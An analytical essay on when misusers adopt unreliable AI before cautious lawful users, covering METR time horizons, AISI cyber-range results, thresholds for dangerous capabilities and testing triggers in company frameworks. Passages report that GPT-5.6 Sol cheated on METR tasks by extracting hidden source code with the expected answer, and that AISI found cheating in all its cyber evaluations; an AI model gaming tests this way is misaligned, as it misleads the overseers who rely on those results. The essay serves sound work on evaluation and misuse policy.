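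In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, four times as much as in mid-August. OpenAI's staff don't pay those prices, and Johnston and colleagues say the company doesn't limit how much AI they use, so the amount doesn't prove that each task was worth its cost. A survey in the November report gives better evidence of value. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and the respondents worked for a company that sells these agents. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' poor judgment and "AI slop".

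OpenAI's mathematical work shows how quickly other people's checks can catch a mistake. On 6 October 2026 the company published a large set of AI-written results, many with versions that a computer could check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The mistake caused some embarrassment and took up some experts' time, but the other results remained useful.

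### Rewriting programs and rebuilding games

Programmers who rewrite a program in another language can check their work by giving the old and new versions the same input and comparing the results. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days by supervising Claude. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

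Code that passes the comparison may still contain errors, because the comparison covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. In a field report on scientific software, OpenAI also warns that a rewrite without a clear owner may become "tomorrow's abandoned code". An undetected error, or a program that nobody understands, may harm people who had no part in the decision to use AI.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have an even better check. In matching decompilation, the strictest form of this work, they compile the reconstructed code into a program and compare it with the original byte by byte. An agent can try thousands of variations overnight and keep the one that matches. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) gives this automatic comparison as the reason the work suits AI. By October 2026, hobbyists were using agents for projects that had once taken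 teams of volunteers years. Some of these projects are in a legal gray area because the games are under copyright, but the hobbyists mean no harm.

### Students and hobbyists

Students adopted chatbots faster than almost any industry did. Freeman (2025) questioned 1,041 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. The share who used AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025, and the share who used it for assessed work rose from 53% to 88%. About half worried about false answers, and a similar share worried about being accused of cheating.

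A student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem loses little if the explanation is muddled, because they can turn to a textbook. An error matters more when the student submits the answer for a grade. Some of this use breaks university rules, so students are not a purely legitimate group, but explaining concepts was among the most common uses in the survey.

People also use AI for personal tasks where mistakes hardly matter, such as choosing a recipe or planning a trip. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that by mid-2025, more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to paid work. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. Even if only a small fraction of them used it carelessly, they would outnumber the members of every cybercrime forum described earlier.

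### Prescriptions in Utah

Failures are much more serious in medicine, but Utah's experiments show how a cautious market can begin using AI anyway. The state lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from its ordinary rules. On 5 October 2026 it began a one-year trial in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

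The price explains why the company wants the reviews to become rarer. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spends three minutes on a prescription, the review costs $7.50, which is more than the patient pays for a month of the service. Unless the AI can eventually work with little supervision, the service will lose money at that price.

The early reviews will catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If one patient in a hundred received a bad prescription, the first 500 patients would almost certainly include at least one such case. If the rate were one in a thousand, there would be a 61% chance that the 500 included none. Missing an error that rare may be acceptable for acne creams, since a poor choice usually means a rash or a wasted month, but not for a drug that can stop the heart. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the state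 limited the trial to treatments applied to the skin. The state thus reduced the harm an error could cause instead of waiting for a more reliable system.

An earlier Utah trial shows why a company's own test results may not be enough. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Before the trial, the company's data showed that the system matched doctors' decisions in more than 99% of cases, a state official said in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of the trial, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with only 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors would therefore have refused or changed six or seven renewals in every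 hundred cases.

The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Two doctors may also disagree without either endangering the patient. But a 9% disagreement rate would be hard to accept in an unsupervised system, and doctors were still checking every case in this one. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University considers these checks one of the trial's meaningful safeguards. Doctors are to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

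### Waymo's record and the freeway suspension

No one can review a driverless car's decisions before they take effect. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and started taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. In Waymo's analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

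Despite that record, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

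Regulators may worry about unusual situations even when driverless cars have an excellent average safety record. At half a million rides a week, a mistake that happens once in a million rides happens about every two weeks. Unlike human drivers, driverless cars also share software, so a situation that confuses one may confuse thousands, and several may make the same mistake at the same place, as they did at the construction site.

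Even 270 million miles of driving provides little evidence about death rates. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Collecting this much evidence took Waymo years and cost billions of dollars, while a swindler can find out within days whether a new method makes money.

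### Why better models may not speed up careful users

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly through dangerous work regardless of how good the models are. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Adoption may require companies to reorganize their work and legislators to change the law, both of which take longer than changing software. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan therefore expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

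Their evidence includes a list of about 50 systems that predict what individual people will do, such as commit another crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old, which suggests that institutions making serious decisions are slow to modernize. But the old methods may survive because newer ones barely improve on them. When Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited 160 teams to predict how children's lives would turn out, the best complex models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

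Institutions where mistakes can do serious harm, such as hospitals, do not always wait for proof that an AI system works, and some adopt an unreliable one because they overestimate it. According to the British magazine Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for predicting illnesses such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail in real use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested one such tool on records from a Michigan hospital system. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. They could adopt it early because it only advised doctors, but doctors who get many false alarms may start to ignore them.

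Codex usage supports the view that adoption depends on more than model quality. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of OpenAI's active business users had used the agent in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of personal users and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. All three groups could get much the same technology, and Johnston and colleagues attribute the difference to access to files, managers' expectations, skills and arrangements for reviewing the work. The higher rate among businesses is also evidence against the idea that careless users adopt first, since companies have more to lose from a bad result than individuals do. However, companies that pay for OpenAI's products were probably already keen on AI.

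If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, faster progress will shorten the misuse lead less than the earlier calculation implied. In that calculation, a bank waited about 20 months for AI to become reliable enough. If the bank then needs another two years for trials, approvals and training, the total wait is about 44 months. If models improved twice as fast, the wait would fall only to about 34 months, because the two years would stay the same. A fraudster doesn't need a committee's approval, so part of the lead would remain even if models became reliable immediately.

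*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that dangerous industries adopt slowly and that capability runs ahead of reliability, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's overall impact. The objection has some merit when applied to the timing of misuse, because slow adoption by hospitals is weak evidence about what people outside hospitals are already doing.

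### Which industries use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, according to the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It reached roughly 18% by the end of 2025, partly because the survey had begun asking about AI use in any business task instead of only in producing goods and services.

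In August 2025 about a quarter of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, about ten times the share among hotels and restaurants. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that businesses without AI most often said it did not apply to what they do. A cook has less use for a chatbot than a programmer does, however well it works, so the gap is not evidence that restaurants are more afraid of mistakes than software companies.

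Anthropic's data show the same concentration. Programming made up 36% of conversations with Claude in that edition and 44% of traffic from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. Educational tasks made up 12% of conversations. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these figures overstate programming's share of all AI use.

Industry averages also don't show which tasks people in a cautious profession use AI for. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Much of this use was for paperwork, such as drafting notes that the doctor could read before signing. A doctor may therefore adopt AI early for writing letters but late for choosing doses, because the reliability required depends more on the task than on the profession.

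### Whom misusers precede

Misusers adopt unreliable AI before cautious lawful users do, but generally not before lawful users who can tolerate or catch its mistakes. AI agents are a good test of this because spies and programmers used the same product. Anthropic released Claude Code to programmers in February 2025, about seven months before it detected the Chinese-sponsored spying campaign that used the product. But those spies were letting agents probe strangers' networks before Utah allowed an AI system to renew a prescription.

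Misusers should usually start somewhat later than lawful users with the same tolerance for failure, because lawful users can work openly and models seldom refuse them. The exceptions are cases where misusers want the capability much more than lawful users do, as the makers of sexual deepfakes did, or where the capability has few lawful uses, such as imitating a particular person on a live call.

A hospital's refusal to use an AI system is poor evidence that the system is too weak for criminals. Regular use by programmers and hobbyists is a better warning, because they accept success rates similar to those criminals accept, and they discuss their results in public. This warning covers only the AI abilities that both groups use. Programmers can show that an agent finds flaws in software, but their experience is little evidence of whether it can persuade a frightened parent to send money.

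## Which success rate should count as a dangerous capability

Companies and governments can also test models directly for dangerous abilities. They have to decide how often a model must succeed before they treat an ability as dangerous, and this choice can change when they issue a warning by years.

### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has the best public data on how fast success rates rise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

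METR's tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the lengths at which it passes 50% and 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
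| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. Estimates for individual models are much less certain. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon could be from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take an expert 16 hours or more.

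METR has no dependable figure for the stronger models released since. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Converting success rates into months

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate it. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task,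 as a radioactive substance decays. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task has many steps, failing any of them ruins the whole task, and agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

In this model, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. At 10% success it is 3.3 times as long, and at 99% it is about one sixty-ninth as long. An AI system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete 33-hour tasks 10% of the time, but would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

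The 10% horizon is therefore 229 times the 99% horizon, a difference of 7.8 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the first model that completes a given task 99% of the time comes about 31 months after the first that completes it 10% of the time. At METR's current doubling time, the gap is 33 months, or 27 to 41 months across the 95% range.

This gap is a rough upper limit on the lead that unreliability can give misusers over lawful users. It assumes that misusers start using AI when it succeeds 10% of the time, and that lawful users wait for 99% because they cannot check the output. If lawful users needed only 80%, the gap would be 14 months, and the programmers who adopted Copilot accepted a success rate far below that. Trials and approvals would delay lawful use further.

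### What newer data do to the estimate

Ord's model implies that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The ratio is higher for all six models in the table. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failure change as the task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and gave 0.6 as a typical value for AI agents. With that value, the 50% horizon should be 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which fits the newer models much better.

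The correction lengthens the gap between 10% and 99% to 8.7 doublings if k is 0.9 and 13 if k is 0.6, or about 37 to 55 months. The gap can therefore exceed 33 months, although the assumptions about users still make 33 months a generous estimate for most cases.

METR's logistic curve fits about as well as Hamilton's. The next table shows when models would reach each success rate on a task of fixed length, relative to the date they reach 50%. It assumes a doubling time of 129 days at every success rate, and the logistic column uses Mythos Preview's two horizons.

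| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months earlier | 19 months earlier | 35 months earlier |
| 10% | 7 months earlier | 12 months earlier | 17 months earlier |
| 80% | 7 months later | 12 months later | 11 months later |
| 99% | 26 months later | 43 months later | 35 months later |

On all three curves, an alarm set at a 10% success rate comes at least seven months before one set at 50%. The curves diverge at the extremes, where METR has little data. Lowering the alarm from 10% to 1% might give four more months of warning or eighteen, depending on the curve. At 99%, Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves differ by a factor of 20 in task length, a larger gap than the table shows.

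An average success rate can also hide tasks that a model already does dependably. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third. A misuser who can choose among many tasks or victims will settle on the ones where the model works, so for this kind of misuse, a model should count as dangerous earlier than its average success rate suggests.

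### How testers score dangerous abilities

Developers usually weigh many results together instead of setting one success rate that counts as dangerous. OpenAI, for example, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The scores behind such decisions come in several forms, and the same model can look much more dangerous in one than in another.

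One common score is the average success rate of a single attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses it for short hacking puzzles in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

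Other tests give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI scored the models on hacking puzzles by their chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a public set of puzzles when given ten attempts at each.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and reports complete successes even when they are rare. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. If AISI had counted only models that succeed in most attempts,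 it would have missed the first version's result.

AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which shows progress before any model reaches the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. These averages are hard to convert into a chance of complete success. If every step were equally difficult and a failure ended the run, averages of 22 and 16 steps would imply complete success in 46% and 22% of runs. The models actually succeeded in 30% and 0%. With ten runs each, these shortfalls could be due to chance, or to a few steps being much harder than the rest.

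A low threshold doesn't always give much warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time, and no model in between broke in on only some of its attempts.

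Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol could have succeeded occasionally. If it also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence. With ten failures, the rate could be as high as 26%. A tester needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 1%.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Testers can sometimes estimate how likely a rare behavior is without waiting for it to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model on relatively few prompts to predict how likely it was to give a harmful answer once far more people were using it. They estimated the probability of the harmful answer for each prompt, even when it was tiny, and then studied the prompts with the highest probabilities.

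Researchers have used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, to forecast how the highest success rate rises as the number of prompts grows. With every tenfold increase in prompts, the logarithm of that rate shrinks toward zero by about the same factor. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should work about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

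The forecasts extended to up to a thousand times more prompts than the researchers had tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not a success rate of 0.5% from one of 5%. The method also suits short answers better than long intrusions, because testers can estimate the probability of a short answer quickly, while each attempt at an intrusion takes hours.

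### False alarms and successes nobody can use

Lower thresholds will produce more false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of its Mythos models. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. False alarms also burden lawful users, such as the biologists whose harmless requests were blocked by Anthropic's filters.

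Cheating and faulty tests make a low threshold less reliable. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose 1% of runs end in a false success because the model cheats or the test is broken. An alarm triggered by a single success in 100 runs would then go off 63% of the time for a model with no real ability. But testers can check each success before acting on it, which takes little time when successes are rare.

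Low thresholds can also count successes that a misuser could not recognise. Testers usually know the right answer, so they can pick out the one good plan in fifty, but a novice trying to grow a virus cannot. Scoring a model on its best of fifty plans would therefore exaggerate the danger from a novice.

### Elicitation

The choice of success rate matters less if testers fail to draw out a model's best performance, a task known as elicitation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that weak elicitation can make testers wrongly believe that a model lacks an ability. They suggest giving testers more than the public gets, such as versions of the model without safety training.

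Computing budgets have a particularly large effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is larger than the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons for five of the six models in METR's data. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, so a tester with the smaller budget would be about 13 months behind.

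A low token limit hides an agent's ability on the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a human longer. No model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a fixed limit makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

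More computing helps an agent most when it can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. Testing with larger budgets is therefore more urgent for hacking than for abilities where the agent gets little feedback.

Evaluators also need to examine failed runs. AISI analyzed 6,390 records of its agent tests and found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, but may still be able to do it for a misuser who gets around the refusal.

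### Matching the threshold to the threat

No single success rate suits every threat, but a tester can start with how reliable the misuser needs the AI to be and use that to calculate the number of runs.

Take a gang that wants to break into many small companies and demand ransoms. Suppose that a successful intrusion earns $100,000 and a failure costs $1,000 in replacement servers and accounts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful attack on Zero Energy used about $50 of computing, so $50 is a plausible cost per attempt. Checking is practically free. The gang's break-even success rate is

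(1,000 + 50) / (100,000 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Real networks may be harder to attack than simulated ones. Zero Energy had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If only a fifth of the attacks that work in the simulation worked on a real company, the gang would break even at a simulated success rate of about 5%.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 independent runs, which would cost about $3,000 at $50 each. With only ten runs, all would fail 60% of the time. The tester should spread the runs over several different networks, because a model that always fails on one may succeed on another. Zhao warns that 2,000 results that depend on one another may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

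The gains and losses in this example are guesses, but the tester can state them openly and change them when better evidence arrives. Other threats call for different tests:

| Threat | Attempts available | Can the misuser recognise success? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Dozens, at almost no cost | At a glance | Best of 20 or more |
| Intrusions into many weakly defended companies | Hundreds | Yes, on getting in | Any success in about 60 varied runs |
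| Intrusion into one well-defended network | A few | Yes, on getting in | Best of five, with active defenders |
| Biological weapon made by a novice | Very few | Often not for weeks | Single attempts by novices, without an expert to pick the best answer |

For biological weapons, the harm to others should also lower the threshold. If a group can make three attempts and a government will accept no more than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, the success rate per attempt must stay below about 0.3%. Nobody can verify such a low rate by watching people work in a laboratory, so testers have to rely on written tests, intermediate steps and expert judgment.

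A threshold also needs a margin for progress before the developer's next round of tests. In Ord's original model, doubling the time horizon raises a success rate to its square root, so if a model succeeds 1% of the time, its successor could succeed 10% of the time about four months later. With a k of 0.6, the successor would reach about 5%. If the gang in the example needs 5% in the simulation, a developer that tests every four months should already be preparing safeguards at 1%.

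## When developers test for dangerous capabilities

A margin for progress helps only if the developer tests often enough. In Ord's original model, a success rate of 1% grows to 56% within a year if time horizons double every four months. A company that tested once a year could see the model succeed rarely in one round and more than half the time in the next.

### What triggers a test

The leading companies first planned to test their models each time effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set multiple. OpenAI chose a twofold increase and Anthropic a fourfold increase in 2023, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, because later training can add abilities with little extra computing.

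Newer frameworks leave more to the companies' judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The table compares the frameworks with those laws and with the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

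| Framework or law | Main trigger | Before internal use | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Release of a significantly more capable model, plus a report every 3–6 months | No advance test; analysis within 30 days of finding certain new risks | Each regular report covers all released models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Planned release of a leading model | Covers internal agents that are a substantial advance | When conditions change, for example if OpenAI publishes the weights |
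| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Regular tests, with alerts set below the danger level | Review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | When monitoring suggests a need |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Points the developer chooses, such as elapsed time or compute, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market | Lighter tests during development | Update at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
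| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Review before extensive internal use | When the developer substantially changes the model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

None of these rules makes a test depend on commercial success. They differ more over internal use. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers models that might pursue goals of their own or automate AI research, but not models that could help someone make a weapon. That exclusion is reasonable as long as only employees can use the model. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites experts who believe a determined government could steal a leading model's weights. California's law covers internal use more broadly, but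 it lets the developer choose the tests.

A trigger also matters less if the company can carry on no matter what the test finds. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or already had the stronger safeguards. In the 2026 versions, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

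Dynamic Business' *A polite AI slowdown from Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for mandatory testing by governments or other outsiders. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help train the next one, though Anthropic itself will wait two weeks. Amodei wants the pause mainly to slow down AI that builds its own successors, but it would also give testers time before the model's heaviest internal use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objects that Anthropic's lobbying conflicts with Amodei's proposals.

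### From mid-training to open copies

Soon after a company releases a model, competitors publish others that perform about as well and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding, for each open model, when a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same overall score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

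Other estimates are similar or longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, using METR's data on task length. *How far behind are open models?* earlier estimated 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. None of these figures is specific to hacking or biology, where the lag could differ. They also all measure the lag from the date a model goes on sale, when the developer may already have had it for months.

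The timeline below is for a hypothetical AI model that can break into a small company's network in 10% of attempts when its developer releases it. A lawful product with the same ability would test clients' networks for weaknesses. The dates before release are guesses. The later ones are based on the open-weight lag, METR's current doubling time and the assumption of a constant failure rate.

| Month | Stage | Who can use the capability |
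|---|---|---|
| −3 | A partly trained model succeeds occasionally | A few employees, or someone who steals the weights |
| −1 | Training ends and internal use begins | Many employees |
| 0 | The company sells access through its own service | Misusers who get past the safeguards, and lawful testers who can supervise the model |
| 2 to 6 | An open-weight model matches it | Anyone who can buy or rent enough hardware |
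| 14 | New models succeed 80% of the time | Security firms that can tolerate some failures |
| 33 | New models succeed 99% of the time | Firms that want a product they can leave unsupervised |

By the time the unsupervised product appears, misusers will have been able to download the capability for 27 to 31 months. The length of that lead is very uncertain because it depends on which failure curve is right and how much reliability clients demand, but it hardly affects the best time to test. Even if clients accepted the product at month 14, a company that waited for their approval would not test until 8 to 12 months after the open copy came out.

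### Time to prepare defenses

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why a leading developer usually sees a capability before it spreads. Better chips and algorithms let more people afford to train a model of a given quality, but they also let those who spend the most train a better model than before. If the cost of a given capability halves every eight months, something that first takes a $1 billion training run will cost $125 million two years later. By then, a developer that still spends $1 billion will have found newer capabilities. The biggest spenders are therefore in a position to warn everyone else about a capability before it spreads.

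The argument is strongest for abilities that require a very large general model. It did not hold for sexual deepfakes, which an anonymous Reddit user started with a free program. A leading developer may also fail to notice a capability in its own model because nobody has built the right tools or asked the right questions.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, proposes preparing for a capability before it spreads. She calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". Because costs keep falling, she doubts that governments can keep a capability scarce for long without intrusive controls. She would rather treat its first appearance in a leading model as a warning that it will become widespread, and use the buffer to strengthen society's defenses. That could include fixing widely used software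 to guard against hacking and checking orders for dangerous genetic sequences to guard against biological misuse.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defense. If the developer warns people 90 days before release and an open copy appears 64 to 175 days after release, defenders have 154 to 265 days. A company that updates its customers' phones automatically could repair a flaw in that time, but hospitals, which take more than a year on average to install a patch, would need another form of protection, such as disconnecting vulnerable machines from the internet.

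Preparing a defense can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Developers who use the buffer to find and fix flaws therefore also need to get the fixes to users quickly once they are public.

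### Before outside access, and again after release

If misuse can begin on the first day of outside access, the developer should finish the main tests early enough to act on the results before then. Outside access includes use by trial customers, business partners and contractors, as well as the public. The developer may need weeks to build filters or train staff to investigate suspicious accounts. In the example, testing at month −3 leaves three times as long for this work as testing when training ends.

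Tests before release cannot cover tools that nobody has built yet. In one set of tests cited by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Nobody had trained the model further, so a trigger based on training compute would not have prompted a new test. New tools, larger computing budgets and the option for customers to train a model further are all reasons to retest it.

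A company that runs a model on its own computers can respond to a bad result by adding filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. Suppose a model does $5 million of unforeseen harm a month. The total is $10 million if the developer notices and withdraws the model after two months, but $180 million if people use downloaded copies for three years. To keep the expected loss the same, the developer of the open model would need to make such a mistake one-eighteenth as likely.

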